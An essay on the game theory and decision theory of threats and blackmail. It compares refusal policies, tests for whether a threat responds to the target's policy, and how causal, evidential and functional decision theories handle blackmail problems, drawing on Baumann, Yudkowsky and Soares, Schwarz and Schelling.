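# Threateners Who Are Not Deterred by a Policy of Refusal

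## How a policy of refusal deters threats, and what it assumes

In game theory and decision theory, a threat is a demand combined with a declaration that the threatener will harm the target if the target does not comply. Ransom demands, blackmail and many ultimatums between states have this form. Game theorists study how each party's best move depends on what the other will do, while decision theorists ask which choice is rational for someone already facing a threat.

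One familiar protection against threats is a refusal policy, a standing disposition not to yield whatever the harm in a particular case. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) reports that a pillar of US antiterrorism policy is never to negotiate with hostage takers or give in to them, and that Israel has taken the same stance. The reasoning is that someone who knows he will gain nothing by threatening has no reason to threaten, so the target seldom suffers the harm that refusal risks.

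Some people make threats despite a policy of refusal, and a target who refuses them all suffers for it. This makes a narrower rule appealing, under which the target refuses only the threats that people make because the target would yield. A threat is *responsive* if the threatener makes it when the target's policy is to yield but would not make it if the policy were to refuse. It is *unresponsive* if he makes it whatever the target's actual policy is. The *selective rule* is to refuse responsive threats and treat unresponsive ones like any other danger, yielding if that does less harm. Whether the rule is a good one depends on why refusal deters anyone.

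### The threat game

Tobias Baumann gives a simple numerical example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

The game has three moves. Alice threatens Bob or does not. If she threatens, Bob yields or refuses. If he refuses, Alice carries out the threat or drops it. The demand, D, is what Bob loses and Alice gains if he yields. The harm, H, is what Bob loses if Alice carries out the threat, and the execution cost, c, is what she loses by doing so.

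| How the game goes | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, Bob yields | +$1,000 (D) | −$1,000 (D) |
| Threat, Bob refuses, Alice carries it out | −$500 (c) | −$10,000 (H) |
| Threat, Bob refuses, Alice lets it drop | 0 | 0 |

Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing, so she will not press it if she cares only about the money in this one encounter. Bob can foresee this and refuse, and Alice, who can foresee his refusal, has no reason to threaten him. If all threateners were like this, such threats would rarely be a problem. They become serious when Alice wants a reputation for ruthlessness that will make her next threat more credible, or when she has set up a device that carries out the threat without her. From here on, Alice is a threatener who does carry out refused threats.

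Should she threaten? Let p be the chance that Bob yields. Threatening then brings her, on average,

p × D − (1 − p) × c,

and keeping quiet brings her zero. The expression is positive only if

**p > c / (D + c).**

With Baumann's numbers, the right-hand side is 500/1,500, or one third. Alice can expect to gain $250 if she thinks Bob is 50% likely to yield, but to lose $125 if she thinks he is 25% likely to. A refusal policy deters her by pushing her estimate of p below one third, so it can work even if she still thinks Bob might yield.

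The threshold depends on the stakes. If Alice could demand $2,000 at the same execution cost, she would need only a 20% chance that Bob yields. Baumann also considers a counterthreat. Suppose Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. This is equivalent to raising c to $2,500 and H to $11,000, and Alice now needs a chance of about 71%. But if she presses her button anyway, Bob loses $1,000 more than he would have without the counterthreat.

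A bluffer would drop his threat if the target refused. He does not risk c, so a refusal policy gives him less reason not to make a threat, but refusing him does the target no harm.

### What refusal costs when some threats come anyway

The first inequality concerns the threatener. The target needs a different one because he must weigh the threats his policy prevents against those it does not.

Suppose a hundred people in Bob's position each face a different Alice, and each would receive one threat if their policy were to yield. Yielding would cost them $100,000 in total. If they all refuse instead, and the threateners know it, the responsive threats stop. The unresponsive ones continue, and each costs the person who refuses it $10,000. If five of the hundred threats are unresponsive, refusal costs the group $50,000 and is the better policy. With ten, the two policies cost the same, and with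 twenty, refusal costs twice as much as yielding.

In general, let N be the number of threats that a yielding target would receive and u the share of them that are unresponsive. Yielding to all of them costs N × D. Refusing all of them costs u × N × H. Refusal is cheaper only if

**u < D / H,**

which for Bob is 10%.

The number u is a share of the threats that a *yielding* target would receive, so a target who already refuses cannot estimate it from the threats he receives. If his policy works as intended, the responsive threats never arrive and every threat that reaches him is unresponsive. He may wrongly conclude that refusing achieves nothing, because he never sees the threats it deterred.

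For simplicity, the calculation also assumes that all threats are equal in size, that payment ends the matter, and that unresponsive threateners always carry out their threats when refused. If they carried out only half of them, the limit would double to 20%. Baumann points out that giving in encourages others to try extortion too, so the true cost of paying $1,000 may be far more than $1,000. Those further threats belong in N, and because they depend on the target's habit of giving in, they lower u and favour refusal.

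The selective rule would cost less than either blanket policy. If five threats in a hundred are unresponsive, people who follow the rule pay $1,000 for each of those five and deter the rest, for a total of $5,000, compared with $50,000 or $100,000 under the blanket policies. This relies on two strong assumptions, that people can tell the five from the other ninety-five and that none of the ninety-five can pass for one of the five.

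### Choosing with the threat in hand

So far the comparison has been between policies. Once Alice has made her threat, however, Bob has to choose an act, and it is not obvious why he would refuse and lose $10,000 when he could give in and lose $1,000.

The main theories of rational choice disagree here. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) illustrates the disagreement with a problem called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer holds information that incriminates both herself and the target. She has written a program that will publish it, doing $1,000,000 of damage to each of them, unless the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Once she starts the program, she cannot stop it herself. She predicts the target's behavior perfectly, and she starts the program if and only if she predicts that the target would pay on receiving her blackmail letter. The target receives the letter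 and must decide whether to pay.

In the symbols of the threat game, D is $1,000, while H and c are both $1,000,000. The blackmailer's plan is therefore worth trying only if the target's chance of yielding is above 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 99.9%. She is asking for so little and risking so much that even a slight chance of refusal would deter her.

*Causal decision theory* ranks acts by what they would bring about, holding fixed everything they do not cause. The program is already running, and the target cannot change that now. Paying would lose the target $1,000 and refusing would lose $1,000,000, so a causal decision theorist pays.

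*Evidential decision theory* ranks acts by how good the outcome is likely to be, given the act and everything one has observed. The target has observed the letter, and given that, the loss is $1,000 if they pay and $1,000,000 if they refuse, so an evidential decision theorist pays too.

The blackmailer can go through the same reasoning in advance, so she starts the program. Both of these targets lose $1,000 that they would have kept if they had been the sort of people who refuse. As Yudkowsky and Soares observe, both would gladly pay beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refusal, but they will not refuse without one.

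Baumann is less sure about the evidential case. He counts evidential decision theory among the views on which one should refuse if refusing makes it sufficiently more likely that the threat never comes. I think the two claims are compatible once we specify what the target already knows.

Once a blackmail letter has arrived, the target is certain that the blackmailer has struck, so refusing to pay cannot be evidence against it. Before any letter arrives, or when the target expects more blackmailers of the same sort, deciding to refuse is evidence that future blackmail is less likely, so evidential reasoning can favour refusing.

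*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. The blackmailer's forecast is one of those places. To predict the target correctly, she has to work out what the target's procedure yields when its input is a blackmail letter. The target can therefore ask what happens under each possible output:

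- If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees payment and starts the program. The target loses $1,000.
- If the output is "refuse", the blackmailer foresees refusal and leaves the program alone. The target loses nothing.

An FDT agent refuses, the blackmailer knows it, and no letter comes.

The formal definitions show where the difference lies. V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and a is an act. The notation do(...) means setting a variable to some value and recalculating only what depends on it.

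- Evidential: choose the a that maximises E(V | x, a).
- Causal: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(act = a), x).
- Functional: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(output of my procedure on input x = a)).

The evidential and causal formulas treat the observation x as a settled fact. The functional formula uses x only as the input to the procedure, so whether the letter arrives can depend on the procedure's answer. To many readers this looks like ignoring the evidence. It does no harm when the predictor is perfect, because a target who would refuse never receives the letter. But if the predictor sometimes errs, such a target can receive the letter anyway and lose by refusing.

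FDT does not always recommend refusal, though. Suppose the blackmailer starts the program whatever she predicts. The target's output then does not affect whether the letter comes, the comparison is again between $1,000 and $1,000,000, and an FDT agent pays. It refuses only when the threat depends on its decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory method for working out such dependencies from observation and experiment, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Someone who wants to apply the selective rule faces the same problem in practice.

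### Policies chosen in advance

An agent can also come to refuse threats by adopting an *updateless* policy. It chooses such a policy for how well the policy does over all situations considered in advance, and keeps it even in a situation where the policy does badly. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes updateless counterparts to ordinary causal and evidential reasoning. Under each counterpart, an agent should do whatever its past self would have agreed to commit to.

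Soares and Fallenstein (2015) work through the procedure in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the source of the blackmail problem above. Their example is an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly has a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million, and the agent can deactivate it only by wiring him $100 million. He releases the virus only if he is quite sure the agent will pay. An updateless agent lists the possible policies, finds that "refuse if the virus is out" does best because the researcher then never releases it, and sticks to that policy even if it sees the virus.

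This works even for a causal decision theorist, provided that he settles the policy before the researcher makes his prediction. In a variant that Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, the researcher obtains the agent's original source code before the agent has a chance to rewrite itself. A causal decision theorist then sees no point in binding himself, because the researcher is studying an old copy and nothing the agent does now has any causal effect on what that copy would do. The researcher foresees this from the code and goes ahead with the blackmail. Choosing policies rather than acts is not enough to prevent this, because the agent also has to treat its own choice and the copy's as a single choice, as in FDT.

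Decision theorists disagree about whether refusing is rational once a threat has arrived. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that a rational person may want to bind himself now to an act that will be irrational later. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that recommend their own use. This dispute matters less to someone drafting a rule, because both sides favor refusal at that stage. Soares and Fallenstein note that a causal decision theorist would build agents that refuse blackmail, even though he would pay the blackmailer himself. The two sides disagree again if only the target's own reasoning holds him to the rule once a threat arrives.

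### What deterrence takes for granted

Hostage taking has continued, and governments have not always kept their pledge to refuse demands. Sandler and Arce recall that the Reagan administration traded arms for the release of Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen in 1985–86, and that Israel was ready to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in May 1974.

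Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to ask when a government would want to commit to not negotiating. In their model, the government first decides how much to spend on making attacks fail. The terrorists then attack if their expected payoff is positive, given their chances of seizing hostages and of winning concessions. According to Sandler and Arce's account of the results, a pledge not to negotiate is effective only if it is credible, both sides have complete information, the terrorists gain only from concessions, and the government spends enough to prevent successful seizures. Sandler and Arce consider each condition doubtful in practice.

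A government's pledge to refuse may lack credibility because the government makes it before knowing whom the terrorists will capture. If the hostage is important enough, refusing may be worse for the government than conceding. A government that would concede in such a case does not have a refusal policy in the strict sense. A terrorist who seizes such a hostage expecting a deal is making a responsive threat against a target who yields, and he has judged the government correctly.

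Even if the target keeps to the policy, deterrence rests on three assumptions about the threatener: he looks at the target's policy before he commits himself, he loses by carrying out the threat, and he reads the policy correctly. The first assumption can fail even if both sides have perfect foresight. Baumann finds it just as plausible that the threatener commits himself verifiably and the target, foreseeing this, gives in, which gives each side a reason to try to commit first.

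A committed threatener violates the assumption about timing because, before considering the target's policy, he bound himself to make the threat and carry it out. A threatener who does not mind carrying out the threat violates the assumption that he loses by doing so. Sandler and Arce's fanatical groups are an example, since even a failed mission can bring them publicity or martyrdom. A mistaken threatener violates the assumption that he reads the policy correctly, because he puts the chance that the target will yield above c/(D + c) when the target will refuse.

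## Stating the rule: when is a threat made because the target would yield?

Under the selective rule, a target refuses the threats that people make because he would yield, and treats all others as ordinary dangers. Anyone who wants to follow the rule needs a test for that "because". At least five are available, and they agree about a simple robbery but not about much that is less simple. Six cases help to compare them:

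- A robber points a gun at a passer-by and demands her wallet. He would rather not fire, because neighbours would hear the shot. He leaves people alone if he knows they will refuse.
- A landlord will evict a tenant who does not pay the rent. He can easily find another tenant.
- A company is building a road. The cheapest route runs through a house, and the company will take that route unless the owner pays for a detour.
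- A boulder rolls towards a driver, who can swerve into a ditch.
- A seller would part with a lamp for anything above $10, and it is worth $20 to the buyer. The seller names $18 as his final price.
- In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, both get nothing. The responder announces that she will reject any offer below $5.

In the Ultimatum Game the responder plays the threatener's part. The proposer is the target, and he yields by offering at least $5.

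### Judging the threatened act

Under the *payoff test*, someone who announces a harmful act is making a threat if carrying it out after the target refuses would leave him worse off than letting the matter drop. If he would then do it for its own sake, he is only telling the target what he will do. In the threat game, a threat therefore requires an execution cost c above zero.

A commenter under *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, an online essay on decision theory, expresses this as inequalities. Alice can do A or B, and Bob can do C or D. Alice announces that she will answer C with A and D with B. She wants Bob to do D. He would rather do C, and he would rather she did B. Both prefer B and D together to A and C together. Leaving Bob's choice aside, her announcement is an offer if she would rather do A and blackmail if she would rather do B. Someone selling a car would rather keep it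 than hand it over, so "pay me and the car is yours" is an offer. Alice with her button would rather not press it, so "pay me or I press" is blackmail. Someone else replies that punishing a criminal is also blackmail by this definition.

The robber, the seller and the responder are all making threats under the payoff test. The robber would rather not fire, the seller would rather take $15 than keep the lamp, and the responder would rather have $3 than nothing. The landlord gains by evicting and the company saves money by building straight, so neither is making a threat, and a boulder has no payoffs to test.

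The test is easy to apply to someone whose payoffs are known, but it misses some threats that a refusal policy would deter. Suppose the passer-by has seen the robber's face, so if she refuses, he would rather shoot her than leave a witness. By the payoff test, he is then no longer making a threat. Yet he would never have approached someone he knew would refuse, because he would much rather stay at home than commit murder. The test misses this because it compares shooting with walking away after a refusal, while deterrence depends on how shooting compares with never having made the threat.

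The *purpose test* is whether the threatener chose the harmful act because the target dislikes it. We apply it by imagining that the target does not mind the act, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the threatener would still plan to do it. The company would still build through the house, since that is the cheapest route. If it had instead bent the road towards the house to make the owner pay, it would have had no reason to do so with an indifferent owner, so the road would be a threat. The landlord would still evict a tenant who was happy to leave. The robber's gun, the seller's walking away and the responder's rejection would serve no purpose if the other party did not mind them.

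This test fails in cases of spite. An enemy who burns down a barn because he enjoys the owner's distress has chosen the harm for its unpleasantness, but if he would burn it whatever the owner's policy, refusing him achieves nothing. Threateners can also easily hide their purposes. Another commenter under *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* imagines an extortionist who claims to have discovered somebody else's plan to hurt the target. He says he could prevent it, but the steps are expensive and he has other uses for his money, so he suggests that the target pay for them.

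In *Is that a threat?*, the philosopher Schiller draws the line between threats and warnings differently. Someone who gives a warning informs the listener about the game she is already playing, while someone who makes a threat tries to make her accept a new game in which one of her moves brings retaliation. If Wedge tells Biggs that she will punch him for taking the last slice of pizza, she is changing his game. If Luke tells Biggs that Wedge will punch him, Luke is usually giving a warning, because he doesn't control what Wedge does. On this account an eviction notice is close to a warning, since the lease already makes eviction the consequence of not paying and the tenant ought to know that.

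Schiller's distinction between threats and warnings is hard to apply when a speaker reports her own settled intention. He imagines someone who already believes that she will push anybody who steps onto a rope bridge, is surprised that another person does not know this, and tells him. Schiller also asked people informally whether a sign reading "Trespassers will be shot" is a threat or a warning, and got mixed answers. His distinction is useful for classifying what people say, but I doubt a target can use it to decide when to refuse. A landowner may have decided long ago to shoot trespassers and still have put up the sign only because he expects people to obey it.

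### Comparing with a default

The *baseline test* is whether the threatener's proposal leaves the target worse off than he would have been by default. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* describes blackmail as a situation in which someone else's decision leaves the target with two options, both worse for him than the default, and the blackmailer prefers one of them. In ordinary bargaining, the options on offer are better for the target than the default.

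The best-known version of this test is in Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion. Nozick compared a proposal with the normal and expected course of events, where "expected" covered both what people predict and what morality requires, which can differ. A commenter on the blackmail essay describes a man who will pull a drowning child out of a pond only for $1,000. If he would otherwise walk past, his proposal leaves the child better off than anyone would predict. But it also looks like extortion, because he ought to save the child for nothing. Similarly, when firefighters go on strike, the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering people because they assume different defaults.

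We can make the test definite by defining the default as what the target would have had if the two parties had never dealt with each other. The robber's victim would have kept her wallet, so the robber is making a threat. The tenant would have had no flat, the buyer no lamp and the proposer no money, so the landlord, the seller and the responder are not making threats. The road case also counts as a threat, because the owner would have kept his house at no cost if the company had never come. That seems wrong for someone deciding whether to refuse, since the company will build the road however firmly the owner refuses to pay.

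Baumann suggests another default in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, namely what the other party would do if he were simply maximising his own utility. But a robber who maximises his own utility may well rob people, so the default has to be what the other party would do if he could not influence the target. The robber would then walk past, the landlord would evict, the company would build straight, the seller would take any price above $10, and the responder would accept any offer above zero. With this default, the baseline test gives the same answers as the payoff test in all six cases.

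*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* raises a deeper difficulty. Once a threat has arrived, the default can no longer happen. The target has two options left, and he cannot tell from their payoffs alone whether he is being robbed or offered a trade. Someone who demands $100 to leave a car intact could call it a favour at a reasonable price. To tell the difference, the target has to compare his situation with one he knows is not real, and he needs a reason for choosing that one over all the others he could imagine.

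### Asking what depends on the target

The *policy test* supplies such a reason. It is the question whether the threatener would have made this threat if the target's policy had been to refuse. Let T be the event that he makes the threat. The responsiveness of the threat is

**Δ = P(T | do(policy = yield)) − P(T | do(policy = refuse)).**

The do(...) notation matters because comparing people who yield with people who refuse can mislead. Families who pay ransoms may attract more kidnappers than families who refuse simply because they are richer. In the formula, the policy changes while the family's wealth stays the same.

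If the threatener always threatens a target who would yield and never threatens one who would refuse, Δ is 1. If the target's policy makes no difference to him, Δ is 0 and the threat is unresponsive. Many real threats will fall in between, and then Δ alone does not determine whether to refuse. Suppose Bob would lose $1,000 by yielding to a threat or $10,000 by refusing, and his chance of receiving one is 40% if his policy is to yield and 2% if it is to refuse. Yielding costs him $400 on average and refusing costs him $200. If the 2% were 6%, refusing would cost him $600 and he should yield, although Δ would have fallen only from 0.38 to 0.34. The choice depends on the chance of a threat under refusal divided by the chance under yielding. Provided that nobody threatens only people who refuse, this ratio is the unresponsive share u from the threat game. Refusing is the better policy when u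 is below D/H, which for Bob is 10%.

The policy test gives sensible answers about the robber, the road and the boulder. The robber avoids people who refuse, while the road and the boulder come anyway. The landlord is a harder case because, if he knew that his tenant would never pay under threat of eviction, he might evict her without demanding the rent. Her policy would then prevent the demand but not the harm, so T has to include harm that comes without a demand.

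The landlord might also never have let the flat to the tenant. In that case, her policy of refusing would have prevented the threat of eviction, but only by leaving her with nowhere to live. Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, has the same structure. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers him a lift in return for $1,000, payable in the city. She can detect lies with 99% accuracy, so she leaves behind almost everyone who would not pay. A passenger who reaches the city can truthfully say that nobody would be asking him for $1,000 if he were the kind of person who refuses. This is no reason to refuse, because if he were that kind of person, he would probably have died in the desert. A target therefore needs to ask both whether refusing would have prevented the threat and whether preventing it would have left him better off. In the landlord's case, the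 simplest remedy is to apply the policy test from the signing of the lease onwards. He then evicts a tenant who refuses to pay, and she should treat the eviction like any other danger.

Haggling is harder for the rule to handle. The seller would not have named $18 if he had known that the buyer refuses such prices, so his final price is responsive and the selective rule requires the buyer to refuse it. The same reasoning applies if the seller then asks for $15, and so on until the price is barely above $10. The seller can reason in the same way about the buyer's highest offer. If both follow the rule strictly, the lamp goes unsold and they lose the $10 they could have shared. The policy test identifies the demands that a refusal would change, but it cannot determine a fair price. A usable rule needs a separate standard for that, or an exception for bargaining over mutual gains.

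The same problem arises with a responder in the Ultimatum Game who announces that she will accept no less than $5. If she would accept $1 from a proposer who never offers more, her announcement is responsive, since she makes it only because proposers give in to it. It is unresponsive if she would reject $1 from anyone on principle. The cases below assume that she would accept the $1.

The *expectation test* is whether the threatener made the threat because he expected the target to yield, rightly or wrongly. To apply it, one changes the threatener's forecast and leaves the target's real policy alone. If he would still have made the threat while certain of a refusal, his expectation was not the reason for it. A commenter under *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* similarly proposes asking what the threatener would have done if he had not thought the target responded to incentives. Another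 commenter objects that this does not describe a definite agent, since it leaves open what the target does respond to. Supposing instead that the threatener expects the target to refuse every demand removes the ambiguity.

The policy and expectation tests give the same result as long as the threatener reads the target correctly. They differ for a mistaken threatener who would make his threat whatever the target's policy is, but only because he always expects the target to yield.

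The table compares the five tests on the six cases and three of the variants. "Yes" means the case counts as a threat the rule should refuse. The default in the baseline column is that the parties never dealt with each other.

| Case | Payoff | Purpose | Baseline | Policy | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Landlord, after the lease is signed | No | No | No | No | No |
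| Road through a house | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rolling boulder | No | No | No | No | No |
| Seller's final price | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ultimatum responder | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robber who would kill a witness | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spiteful enemy who strikes anyway | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Robber who misreads a refusing target | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

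For deterrence, the policy test seems the right starting point, because it measures what a refusal policy can change. The other tests are more useful as evidence. A threatener who would be worse off carrying out his threat, and who chose the harm because it was unpleasant, probably cares whether the target gives in.

### Is "I ignore all threats" itself a threat?

A refusal policy resembles the threats it is meant to prevent. Bob announces that he will refuse if Alice demands $1,000, so that she won't make the demand. If she makes it anyway and presses her button after he refuses, he ends up $9,000 worse off than if he had paid, and she ends up $1,500 worse off.

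Bob's announcement that he will refuse is a threat by the payoff test, because refusing would leave him worse off than yielding. It is also a threat by the purpose test, because his refusal would be no use if Alice did not mind it. It is one by the policy test too, because if everyone like Alice were going to threaten him whatever he announced, he would do better to yield, so he adopts his policy only because such people give way to it. It meets the expectation test because he expects her to give way. An Alice who followed the selective rule herself could therefore conclude that she should ignore his announcement.

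Schiller describes a textbook game with the same structure. Big Monkey chooses whether to wait or climb, and then Little Monkey chooses. If Big Monkey waits, Little Monkey does best by climbing, which gives Big Monkey 9 and Little Monkey 1, because both get nothing if both wait. If Big Monkey climbs and Little Monkey waits, they get 4 each. Little Monkey therefore announces that it will wait no matter what. If Big Monkey believes this, it climbs, and Little Monkey gets 4 instead of 1. Textbooks often describe the announcement as a threat.

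Only the baseline test can separate Bob from Alice, and its answer depends on which default is used. Bob's policy leaves Alice worse off than if he were softer and she could extort something from him, but no worse off than if they had never met, as long as she keeps quiet. A discussion under *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* suggests a reason to prefer the second comparison. The blackmailer can ensure that no blackmail occurs by not making the threat, whatever the victim would have done, while the victim can only make blackmail more or less likely.

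That difference is real, but Alice need not care about it. Baumann thinks that people accept retaliation and condemn extortion mainly for practical reasons. Extortion makes most people worse off, whereas the prospect of retaliation can keep them cooperating. I think this is a better defence of refusal than arguing that refusal is not a threat. Someone drafting the rule can admit that refusal is a threat in the game theorist's sense and still recommend it, because a population that refuses faces fewer demands.

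### The selective rule inside functional decision theory

An agent who follows functional decision theory needs no separate rule about threats. She compares the possible outputs of her decision procedure, as she does for every other choice, and this leads her to the selective rule of refusing only when the threat depends on that procedure. The comparison also covers the cases of the tenant and the hitchhiker, because it includes the loss of the flat and the death in the desert as well as the number of threats.

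She makes the comparison using a *dependence graph*, in which each variable is a point and an arrow from one point to another means that changing the first would change the second. In the Mechanical Blackmail problem, an arrow runs from the procedure's output on receiving a blackmail letter to the blackmailer's decision, which determines whether a letter arrives. Without that arrow, the graph describes a blackmailer who starts her program whatever she predicts. Whether the agent pays or refuses therefore depends on whether the graph includes the arrow.

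Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the dependence they mean with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure of what the other shows, because both compute the same sum. Both calculators might also happen to be pink, but their colours don't depend on anything in common, so painting one green would leave the other pink. A good predictor's prediction is related to an agent's choice as one display is to the other, while a mere statistical association is more like the matching colours.

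The XOR Blackmail problem shows that drawing the arrows correctly can determine whether an agent pays. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. An evidential decision theorist who gets the letter pays, because paying would be evidence that her house has no termites. But her choice affects only whether she gets the letter, not whether she has termites, so an FDT agent draws no arrow from her output to the termites and refuses to pay.

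These problems specify the graph, but a target who has just received a real threat has to work it out himself. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT takes the graph as an input, along with the agent's beliefs and observations. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has shown how to infer a graph of causes and effects from observation and experiment. Without a similar method for decision procedures, the target cannot use FDT to tell which threats are responsive.

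### Supposing the impossible

Even a target with plenty of evidence about the threatener faces a logical difficulty. FDT treats a decision procedure as a fixed mathematical function. If the function gives "refuse" for a certain input, it could no more have given "pay" than 6288 + 1048 could have been 7337. Yet the target has to consider what would happen if the function gave "pay". Philosophers call a supposition that contradicts logic or mathematics a *counterpossible*.

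The philosopher Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee's report on the theory, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to work out the probabilities of outcomes under such a supposition. He has three specific worries:

- When mathematicians suppose something false for the sake of a proof, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. If the procedure had given the other answer, the blackmail letter would have come, and it would also not have come.
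- An agent who makes the supposition presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. Her degrees of belief then no longer obey the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares want to adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce to support their theory, and that theorem assumes that they do.
- It is unclear what else to hold fixed. If the procedure had answered differently in one problem, might it also have answered differently in another?

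The last worry matters for anyone who wants to treat robbers and landlords differently. When a target considers refusing a robber, he needs to assume that he will still pay his rent either way. If refusing the robber meant refusing the landlord too, he might hand over his wallet to avoid losing his flat.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles FDT's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. But they regard the problem as technical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. An FDT agent also needs only the small part of a general theory that lets her judge how a predictor's forecast would change with her output, and people already do this reasonably well.

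The comparison with mathematicians is only partly helpful. A mathematician who works out what would follow if a conjecture were false does not yet know whether it is false, but Yudkowsky and Soares want their agent to consider the alternative output even when she is almost certain which output she will give.

Schwarz suggests more simply supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in this problem." This doesn't require imagining anything impossible, since some possible agents do choose the act. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar idea, in which the agent imagines running a different decision function, but they argue that this is no simpler because the predictor has studied the function the agent actually runs. The agent would still have to imagine every prediction of that function changing to match.

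I think Schwarz's version is usually enough for someone drafting a rule. A government that asks what kidnappers would have done if its policy had been to refuse is asking about an ordinary possibility. Governments can have either policy, and kidnappers learn about it through announcements and past behaviour. The difficult question is how these kidnappers react, which is an empirical matter. The counterpossible is hard to avoid only if the procedure itself is the threatener's sole connection to the target's present choice, as in Retro Blackmail, where the researcher studies an old copy of the agent.

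Schwarz's other disagreement is more basic. He considers it insane to refuse a blackmailer if paying $1 once would avert ruin and the situation will never recur. By then, not being blackmailed is no longer an option. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also thinks agents can be built to resist blackmail in another way, by giving them enough pride that they would rather suffer the harm than submit. Such an agent refuses even under causal decision theory. Her pride also changes the result of the payoff test for her refusal policy, because by her own values refusing no longer leaves her worse off, even though the blackmailer's position hasn't changed.

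### Does an unresponsive threatener pose a fair problem?

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT agents do best is limited to *fair problems*, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. It does not cover a case where someone gives $1,000,000 to followers of evidential decision theory and nothing to anyone else. A blackmailer who predicts whether she will pay poses a fair problem, because he does not care how she reaches her decision. The problem would be unfair if he scanned her brain and punished her for following a particular theory.

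By this definition, an unresponsive threatener can be fair. If he threatens everyone and carries out his threat against all who refuse, each person's loss depends only on whether they pay. FDT agents, causal decision theorists and evidential decision theorists all pay him and lose the same amount. He is unfair if he chooses his victims for the theory they follow, or for what they would do in an unrelated dilemma. Schwarz mentions the possibility of someone who gives FDT agents only bad options. An engineer who expected many such people would be wise not to build an FDT agent, even though the problem is unfair.

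Some cases are hard to classify. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game in which someone keeps a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what each player does, yet Fiona always loses and players who follow other theories may win. Intuitively, one should compare her result with theirs in a game built around copies of them, but there is no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would like a simple formal criterion of fairness but do not have one.

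Besides that criterion, a formal version of the selective rule would need a way to derive the dependence graph from evidence and to predict what happens when two agents who reason this way meet as threatener and target. Baumann notes an existing result for the Prisoner's Dilemma between agents who can read each other's source code, but he sees no obvious solution for extortion in the same setting.

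*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* suggests, more sceptically, that "blackmail" may just be what it feels like when the mind has concluded, by a process it does not understand, that it should not cooperate. Advice not to give in to blackmail would then leave intuition to decide what counts as blackmail. The policy test is a partial answer, because how a threatener would react to a different policy is a fact about him that the target's intuitions can get wrong. The suggestion still has some force in the cases of the haggler and the Ultimatum responder, because there the target also needs a view about what is fair.

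## Threateners who committed themselves in advance

Suppose Alice commits in advance to threaten Bob, and to press her button if he refuses, without first checking his policy. She would have made the same threat if his policy were to refuse everyone, so her threat is unresponsive by the policy test, and under the selective rule Bob pays her $1,000. If she had checked his policy first and threatened only a target who yields, he would have refused under that rule. Threateners therefore seem to do better by not checking. How much better depends on how they commit themselves and on what each side can observe about the other.

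### How a threatener binds himself

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he showed that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. In one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Once the seller has seen the contract, she knows that a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000, so she has no reason to hold out for it.

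The same trick works for threats. Alice would normally drop a refused threat, because dropping it costs her nothing. But she can bind herself in advance by leaving $600 with a friend who keeps the money if she backs down. Dropping the threat would then cost her k = $600, and pressing the button would cost her c = $500. She presses if k is greater than c, so she would press if Bob refused. Bob can see this and pays, and Alice gets her deposit back.

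There are other ways to raise k. Alice can make her threat in public, so that backing down would humiliate her. She can send a delegate who has orders to carry out the threat and no authority to bargain. She can use an automatic device, such as the program in the Mechanical Blackmail problem, so that she cannot back down at all. Her reputation also matters if other targets are watching and would stop paying once they saw her back down. In that case, k is the money she would lose from them, and a single lost payment of $1,000 is more than $500.

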